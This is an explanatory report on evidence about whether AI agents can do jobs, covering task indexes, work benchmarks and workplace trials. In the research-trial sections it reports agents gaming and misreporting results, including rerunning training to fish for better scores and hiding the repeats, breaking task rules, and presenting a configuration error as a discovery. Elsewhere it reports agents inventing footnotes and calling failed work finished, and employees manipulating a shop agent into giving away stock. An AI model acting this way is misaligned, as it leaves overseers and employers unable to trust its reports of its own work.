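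Adding more human raters would not necessarily produce agreement. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) scored O*NET task statements on how much each task involves producing a first version of something rather than judging whether it is correct. Four people who coded 200 of the tasks disagreed substantially, and the automated score predicted the other coders' answers better than any one coder did. A model may therefore rate tasks about as well as a person, but both kinds of rating are made without observing a system do the work.

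The index also adds less to older measures than one would expect from its definitions. Its ranking of occupations has a correlation of 0.93 with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had said in advance that a correlation above 0.80 would mean that their index added little beyond exposure, and they accept this for the ranking. They see its value in the barriers and in how it separates partial from full delegation, but the results of their human check differed most from the models' on that separation.

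Giving the rater outside evidence can improve ratings. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) proposes using news reports and research papers about what AI has done, so that the result depends less on a model's existing assumptions. This should help with recent developments that a model has little information about, but it still isn't a test of what a system can do. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) uses news and research in a similar way but does not treat either as proof that a system can do a task, partly because news coverage may be promotional.

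### Why 60% and 2.4% can both be right

The results of the three main studies look contradictory if one reads them all as the share of work that AI can do. They are shares of different things:

| Study | Figure | Share of what? | Who did the work? | Who judged it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 60% | Answers to written scenarios | 41 language models | People with experience of the occupation |
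| Somerstep and colleagues | 60% | Required tool calls | One agent | A language model |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | 2.4% | Task statements | Nobody | Two language models |

The two 60% figures match only by coincidence. An agent could get 60% of its tool calls right and still complete hardly any requests, if it made at least one mistake on nearly every request.

The gap between 60% and 2.4% comes partly from the choice of tasks, since the MIT study left out most physical work. But the figures can differ greatly even for the same task, because a model can often succeed at a task that can't be fully delegated to it. Suppose a model calculates an employee's final pay correctly in six out of ten cases. In the MIT study, this would be a 60% success rate. At the furniture maker, somebody would have to check all ten calculations to find the four wrong ones. The Agent Delegability Index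 classifies a task as only partly delegable if its results need checking and correcting before use.

A higher success rate could eventually lead an employer to delegate such a task fully, but the rate required depends on the employer. At 97%, a firm might stop checking replies to routine questions about payday but still check final payments. No single cutoff could therefore convert the MIT results into delegation levels for every task.

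The studies are most useful to an employer for deciding what to test first. If the furniture maker wants quick results, it could begin with short digital tasks that need no signature, which the index suggests are the best candidates for full delegation. If it mainly wants to know whether the whole job is beyond an AI system's abilities, it should begin with the tasks that have barriers.

Neither approach can replace the firm's own test, even for the models tested. The MIT study has 60,845 scores for 41 models, or about 1,500 per model. That averages fewer than two scores per model for each O*NET occupation, while a payroll clerk has 21 listed tasks.

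## How do AI agents fare on complete pieces of professional work?

The studies of whole task lists tested written answers, used simulated software or collected ratings, so they can't show whether an agent produces a spreadsheet, report or video that somebody would pay for. Four benchmarks released between September 2025 and May 2026 come closer. In each, an agent gets a request, usually with some files, and works alone until it submits a finished result. The best published scores range from 15.8% to 83%, partly because the benchmarks measure different things.

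### Work with the information supplied

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The OpenAI researchers recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each of the 1,320 tasks takes a professional seven hours on average.

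*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI of three of the four benchmarks, summarises some of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The agent gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and submits the quote as another spreadsheet.

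For 220 of the tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues gave experts in the same occupation the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts may still have recognised some models by their style, and Grok's work occasionally included its name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with its work ranked better than or equal to the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. OpenAI later reported 83% for GPT-5.4. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares that figure with results from its own benchmark.

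A score of 74% is good evidence that experts usually liked the model's work at least as much as the professional's, but it doesn't mean that the model completed 74% of the tasks. The experts compared the model's work with one professional's, and either piece could be good enough or not. Two equally good professionals who tied in 14% of comparisons, as GPT-5.2 Pro did, would each win or tie only 57% of the time. An employer would also need to know what was wrong with the model's work in the other 26% of comparisons.

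In the first round, most models lost mainly because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. All of them sometimes made up data or miscalculated. Bad formatting in a price quote is easy to fix, but a wrong price may go unnoticed until the client has accepted it.

Web access may also have made some tasks easier for the models than they were for the professionals. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

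### Finding the right files

The account manager's agent has only the price list to read. In most offices, the right file is among hundreds of others, and two of the benchmarks test whether an agent can find it.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses 33 simulated projects in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals hired by the company Mercor spent five to ten days on each project, in roles such as partner and associate. They emailed each other, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides, leaving an average of 166 files per project. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can do only by using these files.

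In one task, the agent has to decide whether information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The folder contains details of the breach and articles about the GDPR, but also files about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside the EU.

The professionals estimated that their tasks took 1.8 hours on average. Others who did a sample of 96 tasks from scratch needed about 82 minutes per task. A language model checks each answer against a list of about four essential requirements, and the agent passes only if its answer meets all of them. The best agent in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30% in February.

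Vidgen and colleagues ran every task eight times, which gives some idea of how often the agents failed because they couldn't do the task. GPT-5.2 passed 40% of the tasks at least once and failed the other 60% all eight times. Eight failures in a row are unlikely if the true success rate on a task is above about 31%, and even that rate would be far too low for an employer to hand over the task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4% of the tasks all eight times.

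Later scores on APEX-Agents are harder to compare with these. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that office agents use, notes that the public leaderboard now uses each model's highest reasoning setting and the latest version of the benchmark's software. A July 2026 revision added financial data sources, so a higher score could partly reflect better tools.

Li, Feng and colleagues instead started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. They wrote 130 tasks in 35 occupations around the duties that workers most wanted to hand over. Reporters, for example, wanted help with checking facts against their sources. In the matching task, the agent gets several years of water-quality data and guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency. It has to find where pollution exceeded the limits, identify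 the communities most at risk and gather the material for a story. GDPval's task for reporters starts later, after somebody has collected the sources, and the agent only has to turn them into an article.

JobBench tasks have an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into chains that follow the reasoning a professional would use. An agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so a correct conclusion gets no credit if the agent skipped the step that justifies it. On the 65 harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result in May 2026, with an average of 45.9% of the available credit. Because this score includes partial credit, an agent could reach it without completing any task.

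The choice of tasks makes both scores hard to apply to an ordinary week's work. The professionals who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could see how leading models answered and revise the tasks to make them harder. Li, Feng and colleagues kept a task only if several agents, over repeated runs, together earned credit for more than 90% of its chains. This filter is a sensible way to remove tasks with faulty marking schemes, but it also removes any task that was largely beyond every agent at the time. In the per-task test, those are the tasks that decide whether a system can do the job.

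### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for paying clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought work samples from the freelancers, mainly through the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the files needed to do the work and the freelancer's finished version. The projects cover 3D models, architectural drawings, animations, music and data analysis, among other work. Freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The average price was $633 and the median $200.

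People judge all of the results, because someone has to open the 3D model or watch the video to assess it. Three evaluators compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the work they ordered. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded in 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, according to the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1%.

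One project is an animated advertisement, about a minute long, for a company called Skyline Tree Services. The agent gets only a recording of the voiceover and has to draw the scenes, animate them and match them to the speech. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reported the July results, shows frames from the freelancer's version and three AI versions. The newer models produced smoother animation that fitted the audio better, but a client would not have accepted Fable 5's version as finished work.

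Another project shows how easily a judge could miss a failure. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 handed in a good-looking picture, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that should have produced the picture was misshapen and had no surface textures. A builder working from the model would have found that it did not match the picture.

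Such cases may explain why an automated judge did badly. The Center for AI Safety built one from a leading AI agent and adjusted it until the overall success rate it gave four earlier models matched the human evaluators'. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose between two systems, but it would be a poor way to decide whether either one met the pass mark.

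APEX-Agents and JobBench also use language models as judges, but the judging is easier because it involves checking specific facts against a list. Vidgen and colleagues compared their judge with human experts on 747 such checks, and the two agreed on 98.5% of them.

### Why do the scores differ so much?

GPT-5.2 has a published score on all four benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare them with roughly the same model:

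| Benchmark | What the score counts | GPT-5.2's score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Comparisons in which experts ranked the work at least as high as a professional's | 71% |
| JobBench | Credit earned for complete chains of criteria | 34.3% |
| APEX-Agents | Attempts that met every requirement | 23.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects that a client would accept in place of a freelancer's work | 2.5% |

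The researchers used different scaffolds and reasoning settings, but these are unlikely to account for most of the gap between 71% and 2.5%.

Part of the difference between the APEX-Agents and GDPval results comes from how they grade work. In APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the requirements on average but passed 24% of attempts, because missing one requirement is enough to fail. In GDPval, an agent's work can contain a mistake and still win if the expert prefers it to the professional's.

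Agents also do better when somebody has done more of the work before they start. They scored 26 to 31 points higher on JobBench's 65 easier tasks than on the harder ones. The easier tasks cover the same occupations, but their files contradict each other less often and the agent doesn't need to search the web. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when the request gave less background. Working out what a client wants and which figures to trust can be a large part of a professional's job.

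Agents probably score low on the Remote Labor Index in large part because most of its projects end in something to look at or listen to, while most GDPval tasks end in a document or spreadsheet. According to Scale Labs, poor quality was the most common problem, affecting 45.6% of failed projects, and the work often looked like that of a child or an amateur. In 35.7% of failures, the agent left something out or submitted a video that stopped too early. The early successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data collection.

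Longer tasks aren't necessarily harder for AI agents. APEX-Agents has much shorter tasks than GDPval, yet agents score much lower on it. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, which a skilled person does quickly. The MIT study of written answers also found that length mattered little. So a short task in the payroll clerk's job isn't necessarily safe for the furniture maker to hand over.

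Scores can differ widely between two versions of the same benchmark. AutomationBench, by the software company Zapier, tests agents on business workflows. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports scores of 69% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its own version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists AutomationBench scores of 41.4% and 18.1% for the same two models. Anyone who quotes one of these percentages as the share of office work that AI can do would have to justify choosing that version of the benchmark.

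### How much of a job do the tasks cover?

Brand and Burnham conclude that full marks on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI can automate a profession. The agent gets one fixed request and hands in one set of results. It can't ask what the client meant, show a draft or respond to comments. The tasks are also separated from the rest of the business. An account manager might know that this client always pays late, or that the factory can't deliver before March, but neither fact would be in the price list.

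They expect high-scoring agents to change people's jobs more than eliminate them. If agents could do all the tasks, people would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, giving instructions and checking the results, as many programmers already do. The benchmarks can't confirm this forecast. But they leave out the planning, the instructions and much of the checking, so high scores would not show that AI can do those parts.

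Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They left out manual work and tasks that depend on proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. The full set contains 30 tasks per occupation, but the paper's comparisons with professionals used only five. O*NET lists roughly 20 task statements for an occupation, so five tasks can't come close to representing them all unless each is unusually broad.

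Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers before writing their tasks. The respondents spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their profession. The rest was learning, administration, communication, meetings and unproductive time. An agent that did all the core work would therefore cover less than half of the working week. Some of the other activities, such as training courses, would be unnecessary if an AI replaced the employee. But someone would still have to talk to a lawyer's clients, which the survey also counts outside the core work.

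An RLI project is closer to a whole job. If the furniture maker pays a freelancer once a year for an animation of a new chair, an agent that can produce an acceptable animation from the brief replaces nearly everything the firm was buying. The freelancer's job also includes finding clients, agreeing on the brief and making changes. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required contact with the client, and the final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

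JobBench doesn't fill these gaps either. Its tasks are also single requests, and they cover only document-based work that workers would like to give up. A job also includes work that the worker wants to keep, which JobBench doesn't test. Li, Feng and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to decide whether AI can replace workers.

#### A high score for one sixth of a job

A score for a whole occupation can hide how few of its activities the researchers tested. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) gave models 615 questions from business school cases. In one, the model had to advise on whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who doesn't fit its collaborative culture. Another model graded the answers against the teacher's solution. The researchers then matched the questions to O*NET's work activities and calculated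 a score for each occupation.

The score for actuarial analysts is 0.93 out of 1, but the questions cover only one of the six work activities relevant to the occupation, so the score doesn't show that AI could do nearly all of their work. Purchasing agents and market research analysts also have scores of 0.93, with one of four and one of eleven activities covered. All three scores come from 13 questions, probably the same 13. These questions give some evidence of how well models can do one activity that the occupations share, but they don't test the other ten activities of a market research analyst.

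The furniture maker's payroll clerk is also in the results, listed as "payroll specialist", with a score of 0.85. That score comes from three questions about one of the job's six activities. Patel and colleagues publish the coverage next to every score and advise people to read the two together, since a score quoted without its coverage can mislead. Some occupations have better coverage, such as financial analysts, for whom the questions cover seven of 14 activities.

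Even for the activities they cover, these scores include partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4% of the available credit but fully answered only 49.6% of the questions. Patel and colleagues consider a complete answer too strict a standard for some open questions, where a teacher might be satisfied with less. An employer would have to decide which missing points were essential.

#### The parts of the economy that benchmarks miss

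Combining many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to cover the same work. Wang and colleagues studied 43 agent benchmarks and estimated that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples they matched involve management and 0.3% involve law. They suspect that researchers prefer work with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. Researchers can check a program by running tests, but it may take a year to find out whether a manager chose the right supplier.

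GDPval had the broadest coverage of the 43. Its tasks cover 47.8% of the work domains and 58.5% of the kinds of activity in Wang and colleagues' classification. These percentages indicate little about depth, because a domain counts as covered if a single task belongs to it. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish a task that is relevant to a kind of work from one that represents its usual scope and difficulty.

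### Could agents be better than these scores suggest?

Agents often do better with a different scaffold, and the first RLI results probably understated what the models could do. At first, agents had at most an hour for each project, and their computers came with little of the software they needed. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it.

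It is hard to tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from these changes, but some evidence suggests that the models themselves mattered a great deal. According to Brand and Burnham, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even though the evaluators had already extended the time limit and added software. In July, Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of scaffold, though with three times the budget per project.

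The setup may still hold agents back. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the agents' Linux computers, so the agents have to use free alternatives. In APEX-Agents, each agent had to manage 79 tools, and Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better writing their own code. In JobBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9% with one scaffold and 30.6% with another. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate in GDPval by five percentage points by telling it to check its work more carefully and making small changes to the scaffold.

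Rapid progress also limits what we can conclude from today's failures. The best RLI score increased sixfold in about nine months, and the July result predates Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A claim that agents fail five out of six freelance projects may already be out of date.

But newer models don't improve at everything. Fable 5 did much better than its predecessors on freelance projects, yet it gave complete answers to 50.9% of Patel and colleagues' business questions, hardly more than Sonnet 4.6. GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026 were also mixed. Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval that ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess. Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual scale means it would win about 44% of direct comparisons between the two. It also took fewer steps per task, 24 compared with Sol's 45. OpenAI's release page for Astra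 doesn't list a GDPval score.

Another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, tests agents on projects lasting several weeks, with many connected tasks and thousands of files. This addresses one of Brand and Burnham's objections, since misreading a file early on may cause problems later in the project. Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol, which corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons. Its analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse.

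These benchmarks have gaps, but they are much better evidence about work than exam results are. An agent that passes an RLI project has produced something comparable to work that a professional sold, and failed attempts usually leave a file that shows what went wrong. The furniture maker would still need a trial in the office to find out how a system copes with a supervisor who sends the wrong hours and then changes them twice.

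## What happened when AI was tried in particular jobs?

Trials in real workplaces tend to be small. A researcher gives an agent a few of their own tasks, or a company has one run a shop or a phone line, and people who know the work judge whether the result is good enough. None of the trials below covered a whole job description, but they include things most benchmarks leave out, such as an editor's comments and customers who want a discount.

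### Three tasks from a researcher's job

In February 2026, Anson Ho tried to automate his own job at Epoch AI, where he also helped write the list of AI research tasks. He picked three tasks that people there had done and that he expected to be fairly hard for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one. A result passed if he would want to use it in practice.

He first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model of AI automation with more than 40 adjustable settings. He gave it the research paper, the address of the original site and a description of the graphs. The agent quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the original model's. In its version, world economic growth started at 5–6% a year, fell to 3% as automation increased, and then rose again. Visitors who had never seen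 the original might not have noticed the errors.

For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho supplied the survey questions, all the results and some earlier articles as a guide to style. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. It also said that forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity because the subject gets less public attention, but gave no evidence for this explanation. Ho then gave two rounds of feedback, about 40 comments in all, as his colleagues do for him. Claude added graphs and links, but new errors appeared, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

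The third task, which Ho called "boring grunt work", was moving a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to the newsletter platform Substack. This usually takes him about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, clicked on the File menu and reported that nothing had opened, although Ho could see the menu. It couldn't select the whole text, so it copied one block at a time. After a restart it began reading the article from screenshots, and Ho gave up. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to Substack, but it left out some footnotes and made up the others. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the garbled draft to more than 10,000 subscribers. Ho was watching and could have stopped it, but nobody would have been watching if he had fully delegated the task.

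He also forecast when AI would succeed at each task on its first try:

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | Works, but with wrong figures | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but not worth repairing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move an article to two websites | Main text on one site, with invented footnotes | 10%, very slowly | Mid-2028 |

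Ho's first forecast has the firmest basis. He thought the website would take a person several days, and METR's trend suggested that by December agents would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person a day. He had no such trend for writing and called that forecast "vibes-based". He finds writing an article easier than building the website, but he expects AI to take longer to learn it, because AI companies earn more from coding and find it hard to measure whether a model's prose has improved.

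By these forecasts, AI has at most about a 50% chance of being able to do all three tasks by the end of 2028, because that is its chance on the article alone. Ho doesn't expect to lose his job even then. The three tasks are only part of what he does, and he didn't look for the ones hardest to automate. For example, even if Claude came to write better questions for a podcast interview than Epoch AI's staff do, somebody would still have to follow up on the guest's answers during the recording.

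#### The same employer, eight months later

Epoch AI ran a larger version of the trial in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help, whereas Ho had given Claude comments.

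Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the criteria may not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier criteria. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

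One of the errors would have been serious if nobody had caught it. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. An employer who read only the report would have come away with a false belief about the models, and the 65% score does not show this risk.

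The result would also have looked better for AI if Epoch AI had not removed a simple chart-making task from the test. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step in their own work. Removing such tasks is sensible when a test is meant to track progress. But if an employer keeps removing the tasks that AI has learned to do, the system will keep failing all the remaining tasks, however much of the job it has taken over. In the per-task test, the chart task should stay on the list, marked as a pass.

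Epoch AI has since repeated the test with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. These results make the low chances Ho gave for the end of 2026 look reasonable, at least for the website and the article. They don't settle his forecasts, because the tasks are different and none of the five areas covers moving articles between websites.

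In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick was much more impressed by one of the same models. He asked Fable 5.2, in a single prompt, for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and it made a video with a twist ending that he put at about the level of a human expert. He calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He says it still falls well behind people in places, but no longer because of simple errors or made-up facts.

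The two verdicts differ less than they seem to. Mollick let the model choose what to make, so it could choose something it was good at. An Epoch AI designer has to draw a particular chart in the house style, and Fable 5.1 crammed so much into its version that the chart no longer communicated well. Mollick also says his definition excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

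### Six days as an AI researcher

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a much larger piece of work. One of the two unpublished papers was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. The researchers behind each paper wrote the question, so the agents didn't have to do the part of a researcher's job that involves finding a question worth asking.

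Each agent had $3,000 to spend on model use, rented processors for its experiments, open access to the web and several AI tools to review its drafts. The team helped three times. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were almost unreadable.

The agents did the engineering well. They carried out large literature reviews, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. This surprised the team's collaborators. Of the 11 who had answered a question about likely failures, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

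The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own early ideas, and then dropped them after small tests on weak data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that agent's paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

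Each agent could call on an AI reviewer, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents needed to rethink their experiments, but instead they narrowed their claims and added caveats. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have gotten them rejected without a review.

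In a per-task test of these two projects, the agents would pass on running experiments but fail on choosing which experiments to run and recognising when an approach has failed. A research group could use such an agent as an engineer, but somebody would have to supervise the direction of the work.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team who ran the trial say they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself, and that this could affect how they do the research. They recruited collaborators with other views and want future trials to include people who disagree with them. Bias is unlikely to explain all the faults they found, though, since the AI reviewers found many of the same ones and anyone can check the page count.

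#### Matching a published discovery

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a numerical standard instead of expert grades. They asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The standard was a recent method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper describing that method.

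By a generous estimate, Sol achieved 35% of the published method's gains. But its technique made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from breaking the task's rules. Owen and Bye corrected for both, which lowered the figure to 15%, and the remaining gain seemed to come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would therefore have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

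Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of behaviour in their own trial and found no significant cases. Their agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The difference may come from the assignments. An agent that has to raise a number can succeed by luck if it tries often enough, but repeated attempts help less when it has to satisfy expert readers. With so few runs, differences between the models could also explain the results.

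The published method was probably in the newer models' training data, so their task became carrying out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, using a partial version of the method without citing its source. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, and Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text, so coming up with ideas was evidently not the agents' only difficulty.

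This is a harsh standard for judging whether AI can do a job. Many competent AI researchers would not match a particular published discovery on a fixed budget either, and Owen and Bye compared the agents' work with the finished paper, not with the work of people given the same 3,000 hours. The trial shows that the agents couldn't reproduce one good result, but not how they compare with an ordinary employee of an AI company.

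*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for ordinary research work. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, one of the duties on Epoch AI's task list, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. These failures suggest that people are still needed for some of the engineering, as well as for judgment. Code that is good enough for one experiment may fall far short of what a service with millions of users requires.

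### A shopkeeper that gave away the stock

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude set prices, answered customers, searched the web for products and ordered stock. People had to fill the shelves because Claude couldn't do physical work. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed testing what they could persuade Claude to do.

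The Argument describes how employees persuaded an AI agent running a shop to stock tungsten cubes, which ended up on desks all over the building. The agent also gave away products to people who merely claimed to have a discount code. After Anthropic dealt with that problem, the agent gave too many refunds and store credits instead. The shop lost money for months.

Anthropic then added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper focused on profit. The shop eventually started to make money, although Seymour Cash also allowed excessive refunds. The Argument concludes that the business only worked once one agent was responsible for the goal and another for the tasks. But Anthropic had also moved to newer Claude models and given the shopkeeper better tools, so the second agent may explain only part of the improvement.

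The shop has one advantage over the research trials: nobody needs to grade the work, because the result shows up as a profit or a loss. But profit combines the results of many tasks, so it can hide a failure at one of them. If the markup on drinks is high enough, it can cover many unjustified refunds, and the owner may not notice that the agent still can't refuse a customer. An owner who wanted to leave the post empty would have to test refusals separately, as the furniture maker did with suspicious changes of bank details.

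The customers were also unusual in making up discount codes to see what would happen. The agent might have done better in an ordinary office, and much worse in an online shop, where strangers try such tricks for money and can tell each other what works.

### Customer service: what did the companies count?

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia made claims about whole groups of employees. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna described this as the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11.

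These figures count conversations and minutes, with some evidence of quality, but they don't show which of an agent's tasks the assistant could do. The easiest questions are also the most likely to go to software. Suppose the two thirds of chats that the assistant handles would each have taken a person five minutes, while the rest take 20 minutes each. The assistant would then save only a third of the working time. The remaining agents would have a harder job, made up almost entirely of disputes and unusual cases.

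In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept its AI assistant, though many commentators took the change as an admission that the assistant had failed. Later that year, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. The assistant could do a large amount of one kind of work, but Klarna still needed people for the rest.

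In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, saying that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors.

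Even the bank's own figure was weak support for 45 redundancies. Divided among 45 people over a five-day week, 2,000 calls come to about nine per person per day, which would be a light workload in most call centres. The figure also doesn't show what happened to the callers. Someone who gives up on a bot and calls back the next day may be counted first as an avoided call and then as a new one.

Neither company published results for each task in the job, which would have shown whether the software could deal with, for example, a fraud victim or a customer who has just lost a spouse and needs access to a joint account. The cases are still better evidence than most benchmarks about what happens after an employer acts on a replacement claim, because the customers were real and being wrong had consequences.

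### Which failures recur?

Feedback often fixed the fault somebody had pointed out but not its cause. Claude added the graphs Ho asked for, but other errors appeared in the article. The research agents responded to serious criticism by adding caveats. The shopkeeper stopped accepting invented discount codes and then gave the money away as refunds. A human trainee who learns that a customer used a fake code will usually become suspicious of other hard-luck stories too.

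An examiner who corrects a system should then test it with a different example that depends on the same understanding. For example, after dealing with the discount codes, Anthropic could have sent in a customer with a false refund claim.

Agents also had trouble judging their own results. GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty settings for a discovery, and the website builder handed over economic forecasts that didn't match the model it was copying. In the research trial, the agents had accurate criticism but couldn't tell which points were fatal. In Li and colleagues' simulated business tasks, agents had reported failed work as finished. In these trials, the agents sometimes did finish the work, but only someone who knew the subject could see that it was wrong.

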